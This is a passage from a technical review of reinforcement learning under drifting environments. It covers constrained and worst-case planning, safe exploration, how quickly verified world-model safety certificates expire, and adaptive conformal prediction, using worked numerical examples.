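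The tests also don't cover continuing drift. Exponential decay has a finite total, so HalfCheetah's actuators, for example, can never lose more than 80% of their strength. On the pendulum with medium decay, 95% of the drop happens in the first 60 episodes, or three windows. The system hardly changes after that, and a learner that keeps all its data should slowly recover as new data outnumber the old. The experiments therefore measure how quickly a learner adapts when one nearly fixed system changes into another. Under steady wear, the theory predicts a loss in every episode for as long as the wear lasts, but no experiment here tests this. Iten and colleagues list abrupt and cyclic changes as future work.

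### The radio-controlled car

The last experiment uses a real radio-controlled car, which has to turn around and park at a target. At full throttle, the best way to do this is to slide into place. After episode 14, the maximum throttle decays to 25% of its initial value over three episodes, so sliding no longer works and the car has to park in the ordinary way.

R-OMBRL and SOMBRL had similar returns before the change. After 30 episodes, R-OMBRL could park the car but SOMBRL could not. In the first episodes after the change, SOMBRL's policy still attempted slides. The results are averages over six runs.

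The car experiment is a cleaner comparison than the simulations. In the simulations, the forgetting methods had soft resets as well as a limited buffer, while SOMBRL had no forgetting mechanism, so the soft resets may account for some of the difference. On the car, Iten and colleagues switched off the soft resets, so the two learners differed only in whether they emptied the buffer.

But the reset came at almost the ideal moment. R-OMBRL deleted its data every 15 episodes, so the first reset came just as the throttle began to fall, and the algorithm then had 15 episodes to learn the new behavior before the next one. If the throttle had failed at episode 17 instead, the data from full throttle would have stayed in the buffer until episode 30. The experiment shows that stale data can prevent a real car from adapting and that deleting them at the right time solves the problem. It doesn't show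 how well a fixed schedule works when the time of the change is unknown. The sliding window would have depended less on the timing, but Iten and colleagues did not report testing it on the car.

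## Safety constraints and worst-case planning under drift

A regret bound limits how much reward a learner loses, but not how often it causes harm. An hour of slow cutting and a broken spindle count the same if they reduce reward by the same amount. Adding a large penalty for harm doesn't improve the guarantee. The bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 1,000 per accident raises the permitted regret about a thousandfold, and the bound allows about as many accidents as before.

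In a constrained MDP, the learner receives at each step both a reward and a separate utility that measures safety. Its policy must reach an expected total utility of at least $b$ per episode, and the best policy earns the most reward while meeting this constraint.

Suppose the cutting machine earns a utility of 1 for every aligned step and must be aligned at least 90% of the time. At the original 5% risk, the fast policy keeps it aligned 83% of the time and the slow policy 96%. The best policy that meets this requirement chooses the fast setting with probability 0.44 at each aligned step and earns 0.71 per step. Constrained problems usually require randomized policies like this one. (All figures for the machine in this section are our own calculations, not results from a paper.)

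### A price for safety

Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, study episodic problems in which rewards, utilities and transitions all drift. The budget $B$ now includes the drift in utilities. Their method puts a price $\mu\ge0$ on each unit of utility and works with the combined score

$$V_r+\mu\,(V_g-b),$$

where $V_r$ and $V_g$ are a policy's expected total reward and utility in an episode. The learner alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

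$$\pi(a|s)\leftarrow\frac{\pi(a|s)\,e^{\alpha[Q_r(s,a)+\mu Q_g(s,a)]}}{\text{sum over all actions}},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+\alpha'\,(b-V_g),$$

with $\mu$ kept between zero and an upper limit. $Q_r$ and $Q_g$ estimate the reward and utility that follow each action, and $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are small step sizes. When utility falls short of $b$, the price rises, and safer actions become more likely. When there is utility to spare, the price falls. The policy is the primal variable and the price is the dual variable, which gives the primal-dual method its name.

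To cope with drift, the learner deletes its data at fixed intervals. On a separate schedule, it resets the policy so that every action is equally likely, but it keeps its current weight on the safety constraint. Each policy reset breaks the 90% alignment requirement, even if nothing has drifted, because choosing actions at random keeps the cutting machine aligned only 81% of the time. The utility estimates are also optimistic, like the reward estimates in UCRL2, so an action the learner has seldom tried looks safer than the data justify.

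The guarantee holds if, in every episode, some policy exceeds the requirement by at least a known margin $\kappa$. It also holds without this margin if the learner knows how much the utilities and transitions drift between one restart and the next. Ding and Lavaei suggest the second condition for problems with good forecasts, such as energy demand. In both cases the learner must also know $B$ and another budget, $B_\pi$, which adds up the changes in the best policy from episode to episode. A tiny drift can switch the best policy, so $B_\pi$ can be large even when $B$ is small.

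Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, replace the price with a running debt $Z$. Their algorithm, Non-stationary Triple-Q, keeps one table of Q-values for reward and one for utility, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. The weight on utility is proportional to $Z$. After every $K^{0.6}/B^{2/3}$ episodes of a $K$-episode run, it resets both tables and updates the debt:

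$$Z\leftarrow\max\{0,\;Z+b+\varepsilon-\text{average estimated utility}\}.$$

The small margin $\varepsilon$ makes the learner aim slightly above the requirement. A second version doesn't require $B$ in advance and chooses among guesses by trial and error, as BORL does. Wei and colleagues reward a guess for meeting the constraint, and they add a small reward for each guess's utility so that a near miss scores higher than a large violation.

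The table lists the bounds for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Required knowledge | Regret | Net violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, known margin | $B$, $B_\pi$, $\kappa$ | $\kappa^{-1}S^{2/3}A^{1/3}H^{5/2}(B+B_\pi)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ | same as regret |
| Primal-dual, known drift between restarts | $B$, $B_\pi$, drift in each interval | $S^{2/3}A^{1/3}H^{5/3}(B+B_\pi)^{1/3}K^{3/4}$ | same as regret |
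| Triple-Q | $B$, a cap on drift in each interval | $H^4S^{1/2}A^{1/2}B^{1/3}K^{4/5}$ | zero for large $K$ |
| Triple-Q with guesses | $\kappa$ | $H^4S^{1/2}A^{1/2}B^{1/3}K^{8/9}$ | zero for large $K$ |

In the second row, a designer can lower the regret to order $K^{2/3}$ by accepting a violation of order $K^{5/6}$.

### Offsetting harm with caution

The last column gives a net total. Ding and Lavaei define it as

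$$\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(b_k-V_{g,k}\big)\Big\},$$

so a surplus of utility in one episode cancels a shortfall in another. Suppose the risk of running fast jumps to 15% while the controller still uses the fast setting on 44% of aligned steps. The machine is then aligned 78% of the time, 12 percentage points below the requirement. The slow policy is 6 points above it. Two hours of slow running therefore cancel one hour of excessive misalignment, whether they come before it or after.

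Ding and Lavaei defend this measure with the examples of supply chains and energy systems, where supply and demand only need to balance in the long run. They also give car collisions and medical treatment as reasons for studying the problem, but the defence doesn't extend to these because a year without collisions, for example, doesn't undo an earlier one.

A sublinear total also permits violations after every change. For a million episodes and a combined budget of 10, the first bound in the table allows a net violation of about 21,500, ignoring constants and the size of the environment. If the environment changes ten times and each bad episode falls short by one unit, that is 2,150 bad episodes after each change. For a billion episodes with the same ten changes, the bound allows 215,000 bad episodes per change. The average violation per episode tends to zero only because the time between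 changes grows even faster. The method also reacts more slowly in longer runs, because the time between policy resets grows as $K^{2/3}$.

Some harm is unavoidable if changes come without warning and can be any size, because in the first episode after a change, the learner still follows a policy it chose for the old environment.

The zero violation in Wei and colleagues' bounds is also an expected net total. Aiming $\varepsilon$ above the requirement produces a surplus of order $K^{4/5}$ over the run, and in the proof this surplus outweighs the shortfalls. With 10 states, 2 actions, episodes of 5 steps, $B=1$ and a policy that always exceeds the requirement by 1, the theorem's constants imply that it applies only after about 10⁵¹ episodes.

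The theorem also assumes that the drift is spread evenly. The drift between restarts must stay within a cap that, multiplied by the number of restarts, is at most $B$. A single jump of size $J$ meets this condition only if the learner overstates $B$ as at least $J^3K^{6/5}$. The regret bound is then of order $JK^{6/5}$, which exceeds the largest possible reward when the run is long. This follows from the paper's formulas, though the paper doesn't discuss it. The primal-dual method with a known margin has no such restriction.

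Wei and colleagues report that, in a grid-world simulation, only their algorithm satisfied the constraint as the environment changed. They compared it with a learner for drifting MDPs that has no constraint and a constrained learner that assumes a fixed environment, so each baseline lacked one of the two features the task required.

Stronger guarantees exist for simpler problems. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) proves zero constraint violation and sublinear dynamic regret for online convex optimization with slowly changing constraints. In this setting, the learner picks a point each round, and its choice doesn't affect future states. The limit on how fast the constraints change makes such a result plausible. If a constraint can tighten by at most 0.01 between rounds, a choice that satisfies it with 0.01 to spare will still satisfy it in the next round.

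### Planning against the worst future

Worst-case planning applies the same idea to MDPs. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that for every state and action,

$$d\big(p_t,\,p_{t'}\big)\le L_p\,|t-t'|,\qquad |r_t-r_{t'}|\le L_r\,|t-t'|.$$

Here $d$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Under this distance, a slip into the next cell is a smaller change than a slip across the room. $L_p$ and $L_r$ limit the speed of change.

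This speed limit rules out jumps but lets the total change grow without bound, whereas a variation budget limits the total change and leaves its timing open. If the cutting machine's risk rises from 5% to 15% over a million steps, $L_p$ can be 10⁻⁷, taking the distance between aligned and misaligned to be 1. The worst risk 1,000 steps ahead is then 5.01%. To allow for the same rise in a single step, $L_p$ would have to be 0.1, and the worst risk ten steps ahead would be 100%.

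The planner receives a snapshot, which is a correct model of the current environment, but doesn't know how the environment will change. The Risk-Averse Tree-Search algorithm (RATS) builds a tree of possible futures from this snapshot. Levels at which the agent chooses an action alternate with levels at which the environment determines the next state. RATS works backwards from the end of the tree. At the agent's levels it chooses the action with the highest value, and at the environment's levels it looks for the lowest value allowed by the limit on how fast the environment can change. The agent then takes the best first action, receives a new snapshot and plans again.

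For an action $k$ steps ahead, RATS lowers the expected reward by $(L_r+L_p)k$ and uses the transition probabilities

$$(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{now}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{worst}},\qquad \lambda=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{L_p\,k}{d(p_{\text{worst}},\,p_{\text{now}})}\right\},$$

where $p_{\text{worst}}$ leads to the worst next state with certainty. UCRL2 also searches a set of models around its estimate, but it plans with the most rewarding one.

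The set of futures grows with $k$, and plans become more cautious as a result. Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal over a ledge or by a detour. Reaching the goal over the ledge is worth 1, falling off is worth −1, and the detour is worth a certain 0.6. The ledge is perfectly firm today, but the risk of slipping can rise by 5 percentage points per step. (The example is invented and ignores discounting and changes in rewards.)

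| Steps until the ledge | Worst risk of slipping | Worst-case value of the ledge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | ledge |
| 3 | 15% | 0.7 | ledge |
| 5 | 25% | 0.5 | detour |
| 8 | 40% | 0.2 | detour |
| 20 | 100% | −1 | detour |

A planner that relies on the snapshot values the ledge at 1 from any distance. The worst-case planner crosses from three steps away but takes the detour from eight, although it has the same evidence about the ledge in both cases. If the ledge stays firm, a robot that starts eight steps away gets 0.4 less by taking the detour than it would have by crossing.

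The worst-case formula doesn't always find the worst case. Suppose an action now leads with certainty to a state worth 1. Another state, worth 0.5, is one unit away, a hole worth −1 is ten units away, and the speed limit allows one unit of movement. The formula moves 10% of the probability to the hole, which gives a value of 0.8. Moving all of it to the nearer state uses the same amount of movement and gives 0.5. The proof misses such cases, so RATS can underestimate the danger. Choosing the transition probabilities by linear programming would correct this but take more computation.

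RATS also simplifies the problem in a way that makes planning more cautious. It limits how far each future model can be from the present one, but not how far consecutive models can be from each other, so the environment it plans for can change faster than the real one.

### The slippery bridge

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a grid where an agent starts between two goals, each across a bridge with holes beside it. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gives −1. Rewards are multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay, so the goal on the right, which is nearer, is worth more. Every move succeeds at first, but over time an agent that tries to move left or right may slide up or down instead, with the probabilities of sliding rising to 0.45. The parameter $\epsilon$ determines which bridge becomes slippery. Only the left one does at $\epsilon=0$, only the right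 one does at $\epsilon=1$, and both do to some degree in between.

RATS planned six steps ahead and always started toward the left. A planner that treated the current snapshot as fixed always went right, so it had high returns at $\epsilon=0$ and low ones at $\epsilon=1$. The returns of RATS varied less with $\epsilon$.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson also compare the average return in the worst 5% of cases. They report that RATS was always best by this measure, even against a planner that knew the future, because that planner maximizes the average over all cases. This result is hard to reconcile with their description of $\epsilon=0$, where the right bridge stays firm, so a planner that goes right should collect the larger payoff every time.

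The tree grows as $(SA)^d$ for a look-ahead of $d$ steps. Even on this small grid, 96 episodes of at most ten steps involved computing up to 90 million transitions.

The larger obstacle to using RATS is that it needs a snapshot of the current model, which a learner has to estimate from past data. Under drift, that estimate is already out of date. Lecarpentier and Rachelson note that their approach could cover other kinds of model error if a bound on them is available. The set of possible futures would then start with a radius equal to the estimation error and grow from there. But a planner that always assumes the worst avoids poorly known actions, so it may never collect the data needed to reduce that error.

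The risk-sensitive objective that Ding and colleagues use is a milder form of caution. It scores a policy by

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta\times\text{total reward}}\big],$$

with a negative $\beta$ for a cautious learner. Compare a certain reward of 4 with a gamble that pays 5 with probability 90% and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 4.5, but at $\beta=-1$ its score is only 2.2. When the drift budget is known, Ding and colleagues find that the designer can choose the level of caution and the restart schedule separately. However, their regret bounds contain a factor of $e^{|\beta|H}$, which is about 150 for this $\beta$ and five-step episodes.

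### Safe exploration relies on old data

Research on safe exploration aims to satisfy constraints at every step, including while the learner is still collecting data. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, do this for a physical system with unknown but fixed dynamics and no resets. They model the dynamics with Gaussian processes and maintain a set of plausible models:

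$$\mathcal F_n=\big\{f:\ |f(z)-\mu_j(z)|\le\beta_j\,s_j(z)\ \text{ for all inputs } z \text{ and all updates } j\le n\big\}.$$

Here $\mu_j$, $s_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the predicted mean, the standard deviation and the width factor after the $j$-th update.

A plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe set under every model in $\mathcal F_n$. It must also reach a state that would provide useful data under at least one of them. The learner gets those data if the real system follows the predicted path, and otherwise learns from the deviation. Prajapat and colleagues prove that with high probability the system stays safe throughout, and that in finite time the learner knows the dynamics well enough to act close to optimally. This learner is optimistic only about what it might find out, whereas the constrained learners above are also optimistic about safety.

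Drift breaks the lemma that the whole proof depends on, which states that with high probability the true dynamics belong to $\mathcal F_n$ after every update. The lemma assumes that all past data come from the same function. In the earlier motor example, a fault reduces the speed produced by a command from 1 to 0.5. With a noise of 0.1 and intervals of three standard deviations, 50 observations before the fault give a range of about 0.96 to 1.04. Pooling these with 50 observations after the fault gives a range of 0.72 to 0.78, so neither range contains the new speed of 0.5.

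Requiring a model to fit every past interval makes the failure permanent. The set of models can only shrink, so if it excludes the true dynamics under drift, it can never readmit them. The requirement is sensible in a fixed system, where a model that the data have ruled out stays wrong. In the motor example, the two ranges don't overlap, so $\mathcal F_n$ is empty. With no models to check, every plan satisfies the constraints "under every model in the set".

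The safe set may grow as the learner finds more states from which it can keep the system safe, but under drift the set may also have to shrink. For example, a car with worn brakes can no longer stop in time from some speeds that were once safe.

In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the controller likewise adds every observation to a growing dataset. At each step it changes a standard control input as little as possible, subject to a safety condition that includes a margin for model uncertainty and can be relaxed at a penalty. The proof assumes that at time $t$ the model's error stays within its stated limit with probability at least $1-\delta_t$, then adds up the failure probabilities to cover the whole run. Adding them up is still valid under drift, but the assumption fails unless the limit allows for how much the system has changed.

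A natural fix is to discard old data and add a drift term to the error bound, as in the Gaussian-process bound that Iten and colleagues use. Their learner can omit this term when planning because the term lowers every policy's guaranteed reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. A safety check needs the term because it compares a prediction with a fixed limit, such as the distance to a wall, and an extra error of half a metre can decide whether the plan is acceptable. The recent drift must therefore be known, and the bound must be tight. In the invented example for that bound, a drift of 0.001 allowed a prediction error of 2.8, which would rule out almost any plan near a constraint.

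The learner also has to keep exploring for as long as the system drifts, and each return to a state must be safe under a model that has become less certain since the previous visit.

### Forecasting the change

A learner can prepare for changes that follow a pattern. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes this for simulated driving, where conditions such as traffic density and other drivers' aggressiveness stay fixed within an episode and change between episodes.

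A neural network summarizes the first moments of each episode as a short list of numbers called the context. A second network uses past contexts to predict the context at least ten steps ahead. The method draws a region around each prediction, large enough to have contained a chosen share of recent outcomes. A third network predicts a low quantile of the car's future clearance, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that increases with speed. Before acting, the car simulates candidate sequences of steering, throttle and braking, and accepts only those that keep the clearance positive throughout the region of likely contexts. If none qualifies, it takes a conservative action.

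Tomashevskiy reports substantially fewer collisions in highway, intersection and racetrack scenarios, including at intensities of change outside the training range. He says earlier methods that infer the context use it mainly to adapt to current conditions rather than to forecast later ones.

His safety analysis bounds the probability of a violation over the forecast horizon, provided that the region around the forecast is the right size. The method sets that size from forecast errors in a sliding window, which suits slow drift. After a change unlike any in the window, those errors are a poor predictor of the next one, and the region may be too small when the margin matters most for the car's safety.

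## How long a verified world model stays accurate

A correct safety check can still approve a dangerous plan if its world model is out of date. A certificate is a proven statement about a policy's behaviour that holds as long as the model's error stays below a stated size. Drift adds to this error, so a certificate is valid only for a limited time.

Take a larger cutting machine, with ten states and five actions. Its owner accepts a broken spindle in at most 5% of jobs, and each job lasts 20 steps. A verifier calculates from the world model that the current policy breaks the spindle in 3% of jobs. The other 2 percentage points are a safety margin for errors in the model. (The machine is invented, and all calculations on it are our own order-of-magnitude arithmetic, not results from a paper.)

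### From a safety margin to an expiry date

Suppose the model's transition probabilities are within an L1 distance of $\varepsilon$ of the true ones at every state and action. The L1 distance counts misplaced probability twice, so at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability is in the wrong place. One can therefore run a simulation of the model alongside the real machine in such a way that, at each step, both move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/2$. Over 20 steps, they separate with probability at most $20\cdot\varepsilon/2$. Until they separate, either both break the spindle or neither does, so

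$$\big|P_{\text{true}}(\text{failure})-P_{\text{model}}(\text{failure})\big|\ \le\ 20\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

A margin of 0.02 therefore allows an error of $\varepsilon=0.002$.

No general argument can allow much more. If the model misses a 0.1% risk of breakage at each step, its L1 error is 0.002, and over 20 steps the missing risk adds up to 1.98%. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) uses a simpler form of the same reasoning. If a model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon=0.001$ and 20 steps, that is 98%.

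Now let the true probabilities drift by up to $v$ per step after the verification. If the model's error was $\varepsilon_0$ at that time, the certificate lasts for

$$\frac{0.002-\varepsilon_0}{v}\ \text{steps}.$$

Even if the model starts out exact ($\varepsilon_0=0$), a drift of $10^{-7}$ per step can use up the allowance in 20,000 steps, or about five and a half hours at one step per second. Over a million steps, the same drift adds up to only 0.1, half the change when the small machine's risk jumped from 5% to 15%.

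The 20,000-step limit is for the worst case, in which all the drift goes in one direction and makes failure more likely. The machine may stay safe for much longer, but the proof doesn't guarantee safety beyond that limit.

The allowed drift shrinks faster as the horizon grows when the guarantee is about total reward, because one wrong transition can affect the reward at every later step. In the Gaussian-process bound of Iten and colleagues, the loss from drift grows with the square of the episode length.

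A verifier can also account for the model's error from the start by finding the highest failure probability over a set of models. Certificates then stay valid longer for systems where most model errors are harmless, for example because they only move probability between equally safe states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reviews the sets that verifiers commonly use, including the L1-MDP, which limits the L1 distance from a central estimate, and the interval MDP, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound.

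To keep the calculation tractable, that review's definition of an interval MDP requires each transition either to be impossible in every model of the set or to have a lower bound above zero. If drift makes an impossible transition possible, the changed environment lies outside the set however wide the other intervals are, so the certificate doesn't cover it. For example, a crack could allow the spindle to break at the slow setting, where it never could before.

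### Renewing the certificate from fresh data

The owner could try to renew the certificate by re-estimating the model from the last $W$ steps. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) gives the error of estimating a single distribution over $k$ outcomes from the $r$ most recent samples. The error is about $\sqrt{k/r}$ from sampling noise, plus the largest distance between the current distribution and any distribution that produced the samples.

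The machine has $SA=50$ combinations of state and action, each with its own distribution over $S=10$ next states. If the learner spreads its steps evenly, each combination gets $W/(SA)$ samples. The noise is then about $\sqrt{S^2A/W}$ and the staleness is up to $vW$. Setting them equal gives

$$W=\left(\frac{S^2A}{v^2}\right)^{1/3},\qquad \text{noise}=\text{staleness}=(S^2A\,v)^{1/3}.$$

At a drift of $10^{-7}$ per step, the window $W$ is about 368,000 steps. Noise and staleness each add about 0.037 to the error. Their sum, 0.074, is 37 times the allowance of 0.002, and choosing $W$ to minimize it would only lower it to 0.070. The sum scales with the cube root of the drift rate, as does the lower bound on regret under steady drift.

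The drift would have to be about $2\times10^{-12}$ per step to bring the total down to 0.002. The window would then be 500 million steps long, or 16 years at one step per second.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which increase the noise. With Ortner and colleagues' confidence intervals and $\delta=0.05$, the noise at a window of 368,000 steps is 0.72 instead of 0.037.

The calculation also assumes that the learner knows how fast the environment drifts, though estimation alone doesn't require this. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) presents a method that uses the data to choose its window and, with high probability, has an error within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) solves the same trade-off, optimally up to constants, when the pattern of drift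 is known and regular.

The adaptive method doesn't give the numerical error bound that a certificate requires, because its bound contains the unknown drift. *An Improved Algorithm* explains that the learner can't calculate this drift from the data because it gets only one sample from each distribution. If the spindle became fragile one step ago, the learner could not detect it from the data. The limit on drift therefore has to come from elsewhere, for example from tests of how fast bearings wear.

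Knowledge of the machine's structure can also reduce the amount of data the learner needs. The table applies the same formula with fewer unknowns.

| What the owner knows | Total error at a drift of $10^{-7}$ | Largest drift that meets the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| nothing more | 0.074 | $2\times10^{-12}$ |
| the certificate only has to cover the current policy | 0.043 | $10^{-11}$ |
| in addition, each action leads to at most two states | 0.025 | $5\times10^{-11}$ |
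| one wear parameter, measurable at every step, explains all changes | 0.009 | $10^{-9}$ |

The last case tolerates 500 times as much drift as the first, because every step provides data about the same unknown quantity. At a drift of $10^{-7}$, it still misses the allowance by a factor of almost five. A sensor that measures bearing wear directly would help more, because wear would become part of the state and the transition probabilities for each level of wear might not drift.

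A shorter horizon also allows more drift. If the certificate covers 5 steps instead of 20 with the same margin, the allowance is four times as large and, because of the cube root, the tolerable drift is 4³ = 64 times as large.

For a fixed policy, the owner could ignore the model and count broken spindles. Balancing noise against staleness for the failure rate itself gives a window of about 8,400 steps, or 420 jobs. The two errors then add up to 1.7 percentage points, just within the margin at one standard error. Counting works better than estimating the model because it measures one number instead of hundreds. But it would mean breaking about 13 spindles per window, and it gives no information about any other policy. It is also useless for failures that must never happen, since a risk of one in a million jobs would show up only after about a million jobs.

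### Low regret with a wrong model

A learner can plan with an inaccurate model and still have low regret. Regret depends only on the rewards the learner gets, and those rewards don't test the model's predictions about actions the learner doesn't take.

An optimistic learner stops trying an action once the data rule it out as part of the best policy. If an L1 error of 0.2 is small enough to reject an action in the larger machine, the learner needs about 250 trials. Reducing the error to 0.002 would take about 2.5 million trials, each of which would add to the regret, so a learner that minimizes regret should leave most of its model inaccurate.

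Under drift, the model becomes less accurate for actions the learner no longer takes. Suppose the machine can also cut in reverse, which earns less reward than the other settings. From early data, the learner estimates the risk of breakage in reverse at 0.1% per step, then stops using it. A worn guide later raises the risk to 1%. Regret stays low because the best policy doesn't use reverse either. Then the forward settings deteriorate, and the planner switches to reverse. Under the model, a 20-step job in reverse has a 2% chance of breaking the spindle, so a verifier that relies on the same model approves the plan, although the true chance is 18%.

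Planning also tends to select actions whose values the model overestimates, because those actions are more likely to look best. The errors in a chosen plan are therefore not a fair sample of the errors in the model. If five actions are equally good and their estimated values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.037, the one that looks best is overrated by 0.043 on average. A certificate for a policy fixed in advance avoids this problem, but a learner faces it every time it replans.

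Prajapat and colleagues present two versions of their method for safe learning without resets. One explores until the model is accurate enough for any task, within the limits of what it can explore safely. The other maximizes reward and learns the dynamics only as far as it needs for close-to-optimal performance. Even with fixed dynamics, the smallest tolerance a user can choose is proportional to the size of the random disturbances.

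Sliding windows and restarts make an optimistic learner retry neglected actions, which limits how old the model's errors can get. But the learner stops trying an action as soon as it can reject it, so the new estimate is as rough as the first.

Retrying actions to keep the model accurate can cause harm. To spread the data from the 368,000-step window evenly across states and actions, the learner must take each action about 7,400 times in each state. If one action in one state breaks the spindle 1% of the time, these trials will break about 74 spindles per window. The cautious learner of Prajapat and colleagues avoids such trials, but it can't discover a safe policy if it can only reach that policy through others that may be unsafe.

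The owner could instead forbid the planner from using any action that lacks recent data. The certificate would then never depend on a stale estimate, but the learner would also never collect the data needed to show that a forbidden action had become safe.

### Verification proposals and changing environments

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods, called guaranteed safe AI, with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proposal covers applications including self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and the control of critical infrastructure.

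Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't support long-term guarantees, because the inputs a system receives will shift over time. They add that powerful AI will create new situations, so developers should assume that such shifts will occur. For example, they suggest that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, which would make the safety results from earlier test drives less reliable.

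The other drivers' habits, like wear caused by the controller, would have to be part of the state, and the model would have to predict how those habits change in response to the car. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each one. A larger set keeps the certificate valid for longer but leaves fewer policies that a verifier can approve.

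One objection is that the world is too complex for a sufficiently accurate model. Proponents of verified world models reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any other approach to safety also depends on assumptions about the world but leaves them implicit. They also argue that an AI system can only be seriously dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would imply that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

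The last argument is weaker than the others because a system can succeed reliably with a poor model. Success shows that the model is adequate along the paths the system takes, and a system that observes results and replans can correct many errors. A safety proof also requires the model to be accurate about paths the system should avoid.

For deployment, the paper suggests verifying a system for a limited period. If the system doesn't pass a new verification by the end of that period, it shuts down or moves to a safe mode. For the cutting machine, the period could be at most 20,000 steps. At this rate of drift, the new verification is the harder part because there is too little data.

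The paper also recommends monitoring the system for signs of model error and keeping a trustworthy backup that can take over. In its example of a self-driving car, monitors check the model's assumptions during operation, and the backup has a smaller safety specification and weaker assumptions about the environment. Weaker assumptions remain true for longer as the environment drifts. Suppose the backup for the cutting machine stops the spindle within two steps and has a margin of 0.05. It tolerates a model error of 0.05, and its certificate lasts 500,000 steps, 25 times as long as the main one.

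Monitors are good at detecting sudden failures but may be too slow for gradual wear. If a transition has a probability near one half, a shift of 0.001 in that probability uses up the whole allowance. The drift produces that shift in 20,000 steps, but a monitor needs about 250,000 observations of the transition to reduce the standard error to 0.001. Rare events are easier to monitor. For a breakage risk near 0.15% per step, about 1,500 observations give the same precision. A monitor should therefore watch for events that almost never happen while the model is right, such as unusual vibration, instead of checking every prediction equally.

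*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) comes closer to automatic renewal. The method keeps an interval for each transition probability, updates the intervals as data arrive, and repeatedly calculates a policy that is robust to all the models they allow. A new interval can extend beyond the old one, so the method can recover when the environment changes, unlike the method of Prajapat and colleagues, whose set of models only shrinks. But recovery takes time, and the robust policy may be unsafe until the intervals include the true probabilities again.

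### Coverage without a drift budget

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen frequency. It scores each past outcome by how far it was from the model's prediction. To cover 90% of outcomes, the next prediction set includes every outcome whose score would be below roughly the 90th percentile of past scores. The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and drift violates this condition.

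Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, remove the condition by adjusting the percentile after every prediction. Let $\alpha$ be the target rate of misses, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set at step $t$ misses the true outcome and 0 otherwise. The method uses a working rate $\alpha_t$ and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

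where $\gamma$ is a small step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the next set larger, while a success raises it slightly and makes the next set smaller.

The guarantee follows from the update rule alone. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes every possible outcome, so the method can't miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the method must miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since $\alpha_t$ adds up all the differences between the target and the actual misses, those differences can't add up to much either:

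$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

This holds for any sequence of data, with no drift budget.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of share prices, with a target of 90% coverage and $\gamma=0.005$. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because the non-adaptive method clearly failed on them. Over moving two-year periods, the adaptive method's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if its misses were random and independent. The non-adaptive method's coverage strayed far from 90%, as it did for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

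A miss rate of 0.1% per step would match the cutting machine's certificate, because 20 steps at that rate give a total of 2%. With $\gamma=0.005$ and $\alpha_1=0.001$, the bound guarantees a rate within 0.1 percentage points of the target only after about 200,000 steps. The first miss also lowers $\alpha_t$ to about −0.004, and for the roughly 800 steps it takes to rise above zero, the method predicts that the machine could move to any state, which is always true but useless for planning. A step size ten times smaller would keep $\alpha_t$ above zero after a single miss, but the guarantee would then take about two million steps.

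The guarantee also covers only the average over time, whereas a certificate has to hold for the next job. Suppose the machine is so predictable that the method doesn't miss for 200,000 steps. By then $\alpha_t$ has risen close to 1. If the machine suddenly changes, the method can miss for almost 200 steps in a row, or ten jobs. The long-run rate is still about 0.1% because good periods offset bad ones, as with the net totals for constraint violations. The method also checks predictions only for the actions that the machine takes, so it doesn't detect errors in the rest of the model.

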